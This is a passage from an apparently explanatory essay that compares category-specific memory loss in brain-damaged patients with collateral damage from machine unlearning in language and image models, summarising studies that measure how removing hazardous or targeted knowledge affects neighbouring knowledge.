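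Another of Farah and McClelland's experiments suggests that a partial cut can do more harm than a complete one. They wanted to reproduce the case of a man who could identify 94% of living things from pictures but only 33% from their spoken names. For nonliving things, his scores were 98% and 89%. They cut connections between the network's name units and its visual meaning units. With all the connections gone, the network scored 0% on the names of living things, 80% on the names of nonliving things, and 100% on pictures. With only 80% of them gone, its score on the names of nonliving things was lower, at 66%, because the surviving connections sent misleading signals that interfered with the functional meaning units. By analogy, an unlearning method that garbles the target may do more collateral damage than one that removes it cleanly.

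### Evolved circuits for animals and plants

Caramazza and Shelton argue that the brain has separate systems for animate and inanimate things. Ancestors who quickly recognised predators or edible plants were more likely to survive, so natural selection could have favoured circuits dedicated to each. Some versions of this domain-specific theory add circuits for other people or for tools. A disease that damages the animal circuit would remove knowledge of what animals look like together with knowledge of what they eat and where they live, so the loss of nonvisual knowledge needs no separate explanation.

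The theory also better explains impairments that separate closely related categories. People tell one animal from another, and one vegetable from another, largely by appearance, so damage to a single visual store would not explain why J.J. lost knowledge of one category and kept the other. Hillis and Caramazza took the cases of J.J. and P.S. as evidence that the brain organises word meanings by category.

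The odd combinations of categories are harder to explain. A defender could explain J.B.R.'s trouble with cake and beer by arguing that food matters for survival, but natural selection is very unlikely to have produced circuits for trumpets or gemstones. Caramazza and Shelton claim only that some of the reported deficits are truly categorical. For the others, a defender can blame poorly matched tests or suppose that a large lesion damaged two neighbouring circuits. That is plausible for any one patient, but if the same combination recurs across patients, the two circuits must be side by side in most people, and we can't use the theory to predict which combinations to expect until someone has mapped the circuits.

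Alzheimer's disease is difficult for both theories to explain. It causes patchy damage over much of the brain, yet some patients are clearly worse at one category. French and Mareschal (1998), in *Could Category-Specific Semantic deficits Reflect Differences in the Distributions of Features*, object that Farah and McClelland's model works only if the damage falls on one type of property and spares the other. Widespread damage should affect both types about equally. The same objection applies to the theory of separate circuits for animals and plants.

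Natural selection has never acted on a language model's weights, but training might still produce separate machinery for separate domains. If it does, collateral damage from unlearning should stay within the target's domain, even if the target closely resembles things outside it. Computer viruses would make a good test because they share vocabulary with biological ones ("infect", "spread", "replicate"), but most people would put them in a different domain. On this account, removing hazardous biology should make the model worse at ordinary virology but not at questions about computer viruses. A model's domains may not match ours, so researchers would have to identify them before the unlearning. Otherwise they could redraw the boundaries afterwards to fit any result.

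### Shared properties

In 1990, eight years before he and Shelton defended evolved circuits, Caramazza worked with three other colleagues on a theory in which a single, undivided system stores every kind of knowledge. Categories emerge in this system because certain properties tend to occur together. Things with wings tend to have beaks, for example. McRae, Seidenberg and de Sa (1997), in *On the Nature and Scope of Featural Representations of Word Meaning*, found that these correlations follow different patterns in living things and artefacts.

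Lorraine Tyler, Helen Moss and their colleagues at Cambridge developed the idea into what they call the conceptual structure account. It depends on two measures of each property. One is how strongly the property correlates with others. The other is its distinctiveness, defined as

$$\text{distinctiveness} = \frac{1}{\text{number of concepts that have the property}}.$$

A property's distinctiveness is 1 divided by the number of animals in the set that have it, so a hump scores 1 if only the camel has one, and eyes score 0.02 if 50 animals have them. Training strengthens the connections between properties that occur together, so a widely shared property has many others to support it and tends to survive damage. A patient who knows only that a thing has eyes and legs can tell that it is an animal, but not which one. Identifying the animal requires distinctive properties, which usually have less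 support.

*Understanding What We See* (Clarke and Tyler, 2015) reproduces sketches that patients with damage to the inner part of the anterior temporal lobe drew from memory. The manmade objects are easy to recognise. The animals mostly have four legs, a tail, eyes and a horizontal body, and nobody could say which animal is which.

Greer, van Casteren and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Semantic Categories from Distributed Featural Representations*, simulated the account with 48 animals and 48 objects. Each animal had 20 properties, of which 15 were shared with many other animals and three were distinctive. Each object had 14, of which six were shared and six were distinctive. An object's distinctive properties came in groups of three that always occurred together, while an animal's did not. The researchers trained a network to reproduce all 96 patterns and then cut its connections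 at random, 10% at a time.

The network identified objects better than animals until it had lost about 80% of its connections. At 90%, it did slightly better on animals, and the difference was statistically significant. It mistook animals for other animals of the same sort, but its errors on objects were spread more widely, and it mistook some objects for animals. Greer and colleagues compare these errors with those of a man with semantic dementia. As he got worse, he increasingly gave the name of another animal or of a broader kind, but he never named a living thing as something from another category.

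Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues (1998), in *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage*, also found that the category effect changes as damage grows. Their network had separate regions for different types of property, but not for categories, so they could simulate both a lesion in one place and patchy damage throughout the network. Aronoff, Gonnerman and colleagues (2003), in *Implications of Distributed Representations for Semantic Processing*, explain the reasoning, which leads to the opposite order from Greer's. Artefacts have a higher proportion of distinctive properties, so even slight damage is likely to hit one, and the number of artefacts a patient cannot name rises steadily. The many shared properties of animals support one another at first, but past a certain point they fail together, and the patient loses a whole cluster at once, such as the four-legged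 animals. Gonnerman, Andersen and colleagues (1997) had already used this idea to suggest that Alzheimer's patients with opposite deficits are at different points in the same decline.

The disagreement is about whether the distinctive properties of artefacts support one another. If they have little support, damage removes them one by one and knowledge of artefacts is impaired first. If they support one another, as a saw's toothed edge goes with cutting, they last longer and knowledge of animals is impaired first. Greer and colleagues can cite the properties that people list for everyday things, where 20% of the correlated pairs among artefacts joined two distinctive properties, compared with 11.7% among living things. But the patterns in their simulation exaggerated this difference, to 35.7% against 2.6%, which probably enlarged the early loss of animals. Their result also depended on the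 scoring, which required the network to pick one of the 96 items every time. When the researchers instead treated a poor match as "don't know", a strict enough threshold made performance worse for artefacts than for animals at every level of damage.

Aronoff and colleagues tested their version on 15 people with Alzheimer's disease, who named 62% of a set of pictures, compared with 85% for healthy people of about the same age. Participants also arranged printed words on a grid, placing similar things close together. The patients put the words closer together than healthy people did, as though the differences had faded, but they spaced plain coloured chips normally. Word spacing was significantly related to naming errors only in natural categories that the patients named badly (r = −0.64), which fits the idea that such categories fail as a block. But the correlation for badly named artefacts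 was −0.36, and with so few patients, the difference between the two figures might be due to chance.

J.J. is harder to explain by random damage to a uniform network. In the simulation by Greer and colleagues, the network did slightly better on animals only after it had lost all the distinctive properties and was guessing. J.J. named nine animals in ten, too many to be guessing. Random damage also would not explain the link between category and lesion site, which *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming* (Panis, Torfs and colleagues, 2017) describes in the same way as Gainotti.

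Supporters can reply that the location of damage matters because brain regions do different jobs. Clarke and Tyler report that damage to the perirhinal cortex, a region on the inner side of the temporal lobe, particularly impairs the naming of things that are easily confused. Animals are more alike than tools, so naming them would suffer most. This accounts for J.B.R.'s kind of loss but not J.J.'s. Explaining J.J.'s loss seems to require some regional division as well, as in the network that Devlin and colleagues built or the graded specialisation discussed later in connection with retraining. Similarity also seems to matter in healthy people. *Is there Evidence of Specialised Semantic Subsystems from Normal Processing?* describes an experiment under time pressure in which similarity strongly affected speed and accuracy, but living things had no significant advantage.

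French and Mareschal add that a narrow category can be fragile because a network may use few units to represent it. They trained a network on the measurements of butterflies, which are much alike, and chairs, which vary more. In one version, which mixed approximations of old items into the training on new ones, the network represented butterflies with two of its 32 internal units and chairs with 19. Losing one unit would then remove half of those representing butterflies or about a twentieth of those representing chairs. Random damage usually hurt butterflies more, but occasionally hurt chairs more.

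These theories predict that damage from unlearning will decrease gradually as a topic shares fewer properties with the target, whatever the topic is called. Unlearning biological viruses, for example, should slightly damage knowledge of computer viruses. The model should also keep general facts about the target's neighbours longer than the facts that tell them apart, so its wrong answers should be the names of similar things. The theories don't firmly predict which categories will be damaged first, because the simulations disagree. They do suggest that a gap between two subjects at one strength of unlearning might vanish or reverse at another, which is a reason to test a model at several strengths.

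### Forgetting a robin

In the earlier arithmetic, "hammer" had no unit in common with "robin", so forgetting the robin left it untouched. Most pairs of real things have at least something in common. Let the seven numbers in each list record whether a thing is a solid object, has feathers, lays eggs, is red, is yellow, is made of metal and is used for hitting:

- robin: (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- canary: (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0)
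- hammer: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1)

As before, the side effect on another thing is proportional to the dot product of the two lists, which here is the number of properties they share. The robin has four properties, and shares three with the canary and one with the hammer. If the robin's output falls by 1, the canary's falls by 3/4 and the hammer's by 1/4. The hammer's output falls only because it and the robin are both solid objects. Any property that everything has in common will spread some of the damage to everything, so a fall in performance on distant subjects is compatible with damage that depends on how many properties are shared.

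Now suppose that the engineer puts the canary in the retain set and insists that its output must not change at all. The smallest update that achieves this no longer follows the robin's own list of properties $r$. It follows what remains of $r$ after subtracting the part that overlaps with the canary $c$:

$$v = r - \frac{r\cdot c}{c\cdot c}\,c = r - \tfrac{3}{4}c = \left(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, 1, -\tfrac34, 0, 0\right).$$

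The change for any item $x$, relative to the change for the robin, is then $(v\cdot x)/(v\cdot r)$, where $v \cdot r$ is 1.75. The table adds two items that are not in the retain set: a sparrow with only the three properties it shares with other birds, and a fire engine, which is solid, red and made of metal.

| | Properties shared with robin | Change with nothing protected | Change with canary protected |
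|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Canary | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sparrow | 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Fire engine | 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Hammer | 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Protecting the canary also reduces damage to the sparrow and the hammer, though neither was in the retain set. But damage to the fire engine increases, because the update has to distinguish the robin from the canary and so acts mainly on redness, which the fire engine shares. If the engineer added the fire engine to the retain set, the damage would shift to other items. And if some weighted sum of the protected items' lists equals the robin's list, any update to the network that changes the robin also changes at least one protected item.

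A large model has thousands of internal properties that nobody has named, and its layers are nonlinear. The example therefore helps predict the direction of the damage but not its size.

### Where the comparison is weakest

A patient may lose two kinds of knowledge together only because they were close together in the brain, where the same infection or blocked artery could damage both. An unlearning algorithm instead computes which weight changes will most affect the model's answers about the forget set, and a retain set usually constrains those changes. The lesioned networks are simplified even as simulations of disease. Farah and McClelland point out that real illness may also add noise to the surviving cells, which would make a network fail on different items from one test to the next.

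This difference most weakens the forecast that losses will follow type of property. Farah and McClelland got their result by destroying units in one region regardless of what each did, whereas an optimised update need not damage everything nearby. The forecast is somewhat more plausible for a method such as RMU, which changes only three layers, if those layers hold mostly one type of property. Even then, RMU changes some weights in those layers much more than others.

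The domain-specific theory predicts little damage outside the target domain, but finding this after unlearning with a good retain set would be weak evidence for separate circuits in the model. Such a set covers many outside subjects, so it could confine the damage to the target domain even in a model whose knowledge is thoroughly mixed together. A fairer test would omit a few of those subjects from the retain set, or run the unlearning without one.

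The forecast that damage will rise with shared properties carries over best, because it requires only shared weights, not a lesion in a particular place. However, the retain set will distort this pattern, sparing protected neighbours and sometimes causing more harm to a distant topic than to a close one, as with the fire engine. The forecast that general facts will outlast distinctive ones may hold even more strongly for unlearning. Patients lose distinctive properties early because these have little support. An optimiser with a good retain set acts on them because the shared properties also belong to things that set protects. In the example, the update acts four times as strongly on the robin's redness as on its feathers.

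The prediction that a category gap reverses as damage grows has the weakest support for unlearning. The simulations produced this reversal mostly by destroying connections at random, and its direction varied between simulations.

The neighbouring subjects that an engineer would test first are also the most likely to be in the retain set, so the engineer could find the model's knowledge of canaries unharmed and never test its knowledge of fire engines.

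## Damage to related and distant knowledge in language models

If damage depends on shared properties, subjects that resemble the target more should suffer more damage. Testing this requires many targets, because the result for any one pair of subjects could be due to chance. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) unlearned 100 different forget sets and measured the effect of each on the target, the rest of its subject and nine other subjects. Their study is not about patients, so using it to test this prediction is an inference.

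The researchers started with Wikipedia passages, which their models had very probably seen in training. A separate, smaller model turned each passage into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. A clustering program sorted the passages into ten subjects, and the researchers discarded any that did not clearly fit one. From each subject they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages. They unlearned each set from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions with the target words made less likely.

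### How damage fades with distance

The main measure was perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. If the model gives probability $p_t$ to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes at position $t$ in a text of length $T$, then

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

Su and colleagues divided a model's perplexity after unlearning by its perplexity before. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. For Llama under gradient ascent, the ratio was 5.20 on the forget set, so the probability it typically gave the correct word fell to about a fifth of what it had been. The ratio was 3.80 on other passages about the same subject and 2.42 on passages about other subjects.

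The order was the same for both models and all three methods, but the size of the effect varied widely. Gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set by a factor of 12.85. NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage to other knowledge, but they raised forget-set perplexity by factors of only 1.05 to 1.65 across the two models.

To compare methods fairly, Su and colleagues define a collateral damage ratio. If $R_e$ is the perplexity ratio for an evaluation set and $R_f$ is the one for the forget set, the collateral damage ratio is

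$$\rho = \frac{\log R_e}{\log R_f}.$$

A value of 0 means the evaluation set was unharmed, and 1 means it was harmed as much as the target. The averages for Llama give $\log 3.80/\log 5.20 \approx 0.81$ for the same subject and $\log 2.42/\log 5.20 \approx 0.54$ for other subjects. By this measure, gradient ascent did more than half as much damage to unrelated subjects as to the target passages.

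Higher perplexity does not necessarily mean lost knowledge, so the researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and tested Llama on them before and after gradient ascent.

| Questions about | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| The same subject | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

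The questions show the same order of damage, but the damage declines differently with distance from the target. The drop for the same subject is 39% of the drop for the target, and the drop for other subjects is 31%. These two drops differ by only 0.7 points, so the questions are good evidence that the target was damaged most but weak evidence that damage keeps declining beyond it. The mismatch may have arisen because gradient ascent made encyclopedia prose in general less probable. That would raise perplexity on every subject without removing many facts, much as forgetting the robin slightly affected the hammer because both are solid objects.

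The result still counts against the domain-specific theory, which predicts little damage outside the target's domain. In this study, gradient ascent was used without a retain set to confine the damage, and the damage spread beyond the target subject. A defender of the theory could reply that the ten clusters came from a different model's embeddings and may not match the domains inside Llama.

Because the researchers discarded passages that fell between subjects, their study shows how damage differs across three levels of distance from the target, but not whether it changes gradually between them. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) partly addresses this by examining individual items in the retain set. The items closest to the forget set in the model's internal states changed most after unlearning, as measured by how much of the original answers' wording survived. *RippleBench* (2025) proposes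 that researchers always report damage as a curve plotted against distance from the target. It adds that a large drop in performance close to the target is desirable when the aim is to suppress a whole cluster of related knowledge.

Some loss near the target might also be correct in the stricter sense that a model trained only on the retained data would show it too. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) addresses this for image classifiers by comparing unlearned models with retrained ones. For several unlearning methods, the unlearned models differed most from the retrained ones on examples close to the forget set, including examples that the retrained models still classified correctly.

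*PrivUn* (2026) finds that when a model unlearns one person's details, the forgetting spreads to people whose details have similar gradients, meaning that training on either would push the weights in a similar direction, and not to people linked to that person in a social network. Under NPO, the correlation between gradient similarity and the amount forgotten was 0.55. Gradient similarity is the closest counterpart in a real network to the number of properties shared by the robin and the canary, so the finding supports the forecast when closeness is measured within the model. Engineers should not rely on their own idea of what is related, since it may not match that measure.

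### Predicting the damage before unlearning

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the collateral damage ratio without unlearning anything. They described each pair of forget set and evaluation set with 80 features, such as the length and variety of the texts and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. They trained three standard statistical models on nine of the subjects and tested them on the tenth. The table gives the lowest and highest $R^2$, the share of the variation in damage that a model accounted for.

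| Unlearning method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.57–0.71 | 0.26–0.75 |
| NPO | 0.54–0.58 | 0.39–0.69 |
| UNDIAL | 0.61–0.87 | 0.86–0.89 |

The low ends of these ranges matter because no statistical model was best throughout, and an engineer would have to choose one before knowing which would work. The test is also small, with only one held-out subject. When the researchers instead held out each of the nine subjects in turn, the best model for each combination reached between 0.53 and 0.87. The paper's rank correlations are harder to interpret because it reports 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama in one place and at least 0.86 in another, apparently for the same kind of test.

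The distance between the average embeddings was by far the strongest single predictor, and more distant sets were damaged less. Alone, measures of this distance ranked the damage from UNDIAL as well as all the features together did, but they did worse for gradient ascent (a rank correlation of 0.43 against 0.54) and NPO (0.35 against 0.56). Damage tended to be greater when the passages in the forget set were longer or closely resembled one another.

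The embeddings came from a model that was not involved in the unlearning. This suggests that much of the pattern comes from similarities in the texts themselves, which any network trained on them would pick up, rather than from quirks of one network. According to the shared-properties theories, people likewise learn that wings go with beaks because the two occur together in the world.

### Searching for the worst failures

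Average scores over a whole subject can hide complete failures on particular questions. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looks for such failures, which it calls knowledge holes. A knowledge hole is a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set does not contain the answer.

The researchers generated two kinds of questions. For adjacent knowledge, they had a language model write harmless questions about keywords from the harmful texts in the forget set. For example, a text on mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. For what they call latent knowledge, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. The reward was highest for valid questions that the unlearned model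 answered with gibberish, with a bonus for variety, and the researchers kept only questions with the full reward. A language model then removed invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer.

A language model graded every answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of answers that received a grade of 1 after unlearning. These answers were usually incomplete or gibberish. Before unlearning, no more than 1% of answers in any set scored that low.

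| Method | Adjacent questions graded 1 | Latent questions graded 1 | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain penalty | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| NPO with a retain term | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% |

The latent questions were selected because models failed them, so the latent figures do not measure how much knowledge was lost. The 98.7% for RMU is 74 questions out of 75. The adjacent questions are more informative, since the researchers wrote them without reference to the unlearned models. Between a third and three quarters of the answers to these were useless, yet the MMLU score never changed by more than 2.3 points. MMLU covers few subjects close to the target, and a model can pick the right multiple-choice option without being able to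 write a coherent answer. Either could explain why the score changed so little.

The latent questions found for RMU were about as varied as its adjacent questions and similar to them in meaning. Ko and colleagues suggest that RMU mostly harms text with specialised vocabulary, so there was little damage for the search to find further away. That would fit damage that fades with distance from the unlearned material.

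Their attempts at repair resemble the engineer's protection of the canary, which increased the damage to the fire engine. They took a model unlearned by the first method in the table and trained it on the questions where they had found damage. Its answers to adjacent questions recovered completely, but it gave harmful answers to 10% of the forbidden prompts, and 65.5% of the questions found in a new search received the lowest grade. With a gentler training target, only 15% of the newly found questions received that grade, but the share of harmful answers rose to 90%.

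They also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the beginning. Over three rounds, the share of adjacent answers with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%, and each new search found latent questions that failed about nine times in ten. However, the researchers kept the retain set at 817 questions, so adding 700 of their own displaced 700 general ones. Some of the new failures may be due to the loss of those general questions.

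### Facts that belong to both sets

A document that a model must forget often contains facts that other documents also support. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes 120 invented professors in five documents written in different styles, such as an interview and a career timeline. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear in no other. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on all five documents and then tried to make it forget one. They also trained a retain-only model on the other four, so this is one of the few studies that can separate collateral damage from the effects that deletion should have.

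| Score (0–100) | Retain-only model | Nine unlearning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Professors found only in the deleted document | 5.2 | 24.3–55.1 |
| Professors found in every document | 98.3 | 33.5–74.0 |
| Professors found only in kept documents | 84.8 | 50.7–69.6 |
| General tests | 40.6 | 35.8–40.3 |

The retain-only model still knew almost everything about the shared professors, so the losses in the second row are all collateral damage. Jeung and colleagues stopped each run once the score for professors in kept documents had fallen below 70. This partly determined the amount of damage, so the comparison between rows is more informative. Under eight of the nine methods, shared professors lost a larger fraction of their score than professors the deleted document had never mentioned. Under RMU, both lost about a quarter. General ability fell least. Damage therefore decreased with distance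 from the deleted text, even though all the professors were of the same kind, and it was worst for the shared professors, whose facts the model could also learn from four other sources.

Some apparent damage depends on what else is in the prompt. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) combines a forbidden question with an innocent one, such as a question about cloning norovirus followed by one about Euler's theorem. After gradient ascent on hazardous biology and hacking, the model's answers to innocent questions had an overlap of 0.23 with the original model's answers when the innocent question appeared alone, and 0.06 when it appeared with a forbidden one. The researchers do not give the same comparison for the original model, which may also give shorter answers to each question when it has two to answer.

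Hu and colleagues replaced a wrong option in MMLU questions with a term from the unlearned field, such as a viral enzyme in a question about abstract algebra. The accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the reported scores for other methods changed by less than two points. The RMU model could still do the algebra when the term was absent, so testing it only on the altered questions would have wrongly suggested that it had lost this knowledge, when the term had only disrupted its answers. Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when a patient fails a test with pictures but passes it with words.

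### Dual-use expertise

Hu and colleagues mention Botox as a case where harmful and harmless knowledge cannot be cleanly separated. Its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, treats migraine but could also be used as a weapon. The shared-properties theories predict that removing the harmful part of such dual-use knowledge will badly damage the harmless part, because the two have almost everything in common.

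Direct evidence for biology is limited and mostly concerns RMU. The Zephyr model that did worse on virology in MMLU also failed a simple question from Ko and colleagues about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. It gave incomplete or meaningless answers to more than 40% of the harmless questions they wrote from biological keywords.

In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) tested a broader range of dual-use knowledge, covering 68 concepts, including cybersecurity and fraud. For each of 2,583 harmful answers, GPT-5 wrote a harmless question and answer about the same concept. The researchers trained models on both sets, then tried to remove the harmful set while using the harmless one as the retain set. A language model scored the models' answers from 0 to 1, rating helpfulness on harmless questions and harmfulness on harmful ones.

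| | Llama-3.1-8B: helpful | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | Qwen2.5-3B: helpful | Qwen2.5-3B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| After training on both halves | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Retain-only model | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| UNDIAL | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
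| RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Gradient ascent left both models less helpful than they were before learning any of the material. RMU and SimNPO preserved much more helpfulness, though they still fell 22% to 25% short of the retain-only model and left more of the harmful behaviour in place. Larger models may lose less helpfulness. In Qwen2.5-32B, the largest tested, RMU cut harmfulness from 0.54 to 0.13 while helpfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.66. Training Llama to refuse the harmful prompts, a simpler alternative, resulted in scores of 0.48 for helpfulness and 0.05 for harmfulness, but this method was not designed to remove knowledge.

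Some concepts were much harder to split into harmful and harmless uses than others, and the hard ones differed between models. Automation was among the three easiest concepts in Qwen2.5-3B under three of the four methods, but among the three hardest in Llama under all four. If the structure of the world alone determined which knowledge is hard to separate, the same concepts should have been hard in both models. Kale and Harris left out the most serious hazards, such as bioterrorism. They also warn that the harmful answers came from an older model, GPT-3.5, so a method could partly separate them from the harmless answers by style.

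Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to prevent the damage by geometry. The method extends the calculation that protected the canary to thousands of harmless questions at once. It records the internal states $h$ that these questions produce at a given layer and finds the few directions, collected as the columns of a matrix $V$, that account for 95% of their squared length. Any change $\Delta W$ to the layer's weights then passes through a filter:

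$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top}).$$

If a state $h$ lies entirely within the protected directions, then $(I - VV^{\top})h = 0$ and the layer's output for it cannot change. In the layers that Ronchetti altered, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, so protecting so many questions still left room for unlearning.

With hacking texts as the forget set, the method cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B complied with from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered every harmless question. But Ronchetti counted any answer to a harmless question as a success, even a wrong one, so this result does not show that benign expertise survived. The model also lost little hazardous knowledge, as its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hacking fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%.

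Another small model, Granite-4.2-3B, did lose hazardous knowledge. Its score fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. The filter protected what the harmless dual-use questions had in common, and MMLU covers much more, so the damage may have moved to unprotected knowledge, as it did to the fire engine. When Ronchetti protected 99% instead of 95%, MMLU recovered to 43.3%, but the hacking score rose to 33.3%. The study does not compare the method with RMU or NPO, so it is not yet evidence that newer methods preserve more dual-use expertise.

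### Losses with sharp edges

All these results are gradual compared with those of J.J., who named 91% of animals and 20% of everything else. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) report the sharpest loss in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They made Llama-3.2-3B forget the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, then tested it on other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, on close neighbours such as the shuttle Columbia, and on more distant accidents and space missions. They also asked questions with the same form as the forbidden ones but an unrelated subject. They counted a forbidden fact as known if the model gave it in answer to any of several differently worded questions.

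| Correct answers (%) | Original | Gradient ascent with a retain term | NPO | RMU | JensUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden facts | 100 | 16 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| Other facts about the shuttle | 44 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Close neighbours | 36 | 14 | 21 | 38 | 36 |
| More distant topics | 48 | 19 | 38 | 45 | 43 |
| Same form, unrelated subject | 36 | 6 | 26 | 34 | 24 |
| General knowledge | 86 | 64 | 85 | 84 | 88 |

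JensUn, which trains the model to answer questions about the target with "No idea", produces the sharpest boundary between lost and retained knowledge. The model lost every other fact about Challenger that it had been able to give, while its score on close neighbours did not fall. This loss is as abrupt as any patient's, but it affects a single named thing rather than a category.

The training data explains much of this. In the older dataset used for these runs, the name "Challenger" appeared only in material to be forgotten, so training did not penalize the model for failing whenever the name appeared. When Peleg and colleagues switched to their own dataset, whose retain set included other facts about the shuttle, JensUn removed every forbidden fact and the average score on retained knowledge fell only from 51.1% to 49.1%. An improved version, JensUn++, held it at 50.5%. Gradient ascent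 with a retain term scored 45.2% on retained knowledge instead of 23.8%. NPO retained about as much as before (39.8% against 40.8%) but forgot far more of the target, with the share of forbidden facts the model still knew falling from 96% to 12%. *What Should LLMs Forget* takes a similar approach, training more often on the retained items closest to the forget set.

These improvements show that engineers can avoid severe damage to neighbours when they know which ones to protect. They also make models harder to compare with patients such as J.B.R., whose brain damage had no equivalent of a retain set. The steady fading that Su and colleagues found under plain gradient ascent is a better comparison because it resembles the blurred losses that most patients have.

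No study described here found a model that had lost one whole category and kept its neighbours, as J.J. lost vegetables and kept animals, but few were designed to find one. Neuropsychologists noticed J.J. because he was unusual. Unlearning researchers mostly report averages, which would hide one unusual result among 100 forget sets. Examining individual runs might reveal a few such models, perhaps with combinations of lost categories as odd as J.B.R.'s animals and gemstones.

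### Subject or type of property

Under the sensory/functional theory, unlearning one type of fact should instead damage the same type of fact about other subjects. The questions with a familiar form come closest to testing this. For example, one forbidden question was how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart, and a matching question was how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Under JensUn, accuracy on such matching questions fell by a third, from 36% to 24%, while accuracy on close neighbours of the target did not fall. Under gradient ascent with a retain term, accuracy on the matching questions fell by five sixths, more than on close neighbours or distant topics.

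Performance on other facts about the shuttle was still the worst affected, falling from 44% to zero under both methods. But the damage was greater for questions that shared a form with the forbidden ones than for questions about a neighbouring subject, as the theory would predict. However, the two example questions also share the words "how many seconds after", so the model may have learned to fail at a pattern of words rather than a type of property. JensUn++ kept the full 36% even with the older training data, so the effect is not inevitable.

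A model trained on pictures would be better for testing whether unlearning causes losses by type of property. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that unlearning images of weapons might make such a model worse at recognising tools and sports equipment that look like weapons, but does not test this.

Existing materials could also allow a cleaner test in language models. Each of the invented professors from Jeung and colleagues has 20 types of property, including a birth year, a hobby and an office number, but the main results do not report them separately. Researchers could make a model unlearn the birth years of a dozen professors, then ask it for the same professors' hobbies and for other professors' birth years, using new wording each time. If accuracy fell more on the other birth years than on the hobbies, the model would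 be losing knowledge by type of property, while the reverse would mean it was losing knowledge by subject.

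## Damage to neighbouring concepts in image generators

Researchers can reverse the picture-naming test with an image generator. They erase one object from the model, prompt it with the names of many others, and use a separate program to check whether each named object appears in its picture. The nearest clinical equivalent is asking a patient to draw from memory, but a model can generate thousands of pictures.

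*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, on 79 everyday objects in 11 classes, such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt named an object and could add a size, a colour and a material, with three options for each, or leave any of them out. That made 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and the model generated four pictures for each prompt. After erasing "car", the researchers wanted the model to fail on every car prompt but still draw all the other objects.

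None of the six erasure methods came close to removing the target object without affecting others. The share of pictures showing the erased object fell from 93% to between 23% and 34%, depending on the method. The share correctly showing other objects also fell, from 92% to between 53% and 67%, with larger drops for objects whose names were closer in meaning to the target's. UCE, which calculates new values for the weights that link the prompt to the picture instead of training them, did the least damage.

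Detailed results are available for one pair of neighbours under four of the methods. Erasing "cup" cut the model's success at drawing cups from 92% to between 8% and 10%. Its success with wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%, which is worse than the average for other objects under any of these methods. But wine glasses resemble cups in shape, have the same use and often stand on the same table, so this example doesn't show which kind of closeness caused the harm.

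Erasing a concept also moved properties from one object to another. For example, after benches were erased, a model prompted for a wooden bench and a bird drew a wooden bird. The unedited model put the property on the wrong object in about 35% of such pictures, compared with 52% to 61% for the edited models.

### Broader and narrower terms

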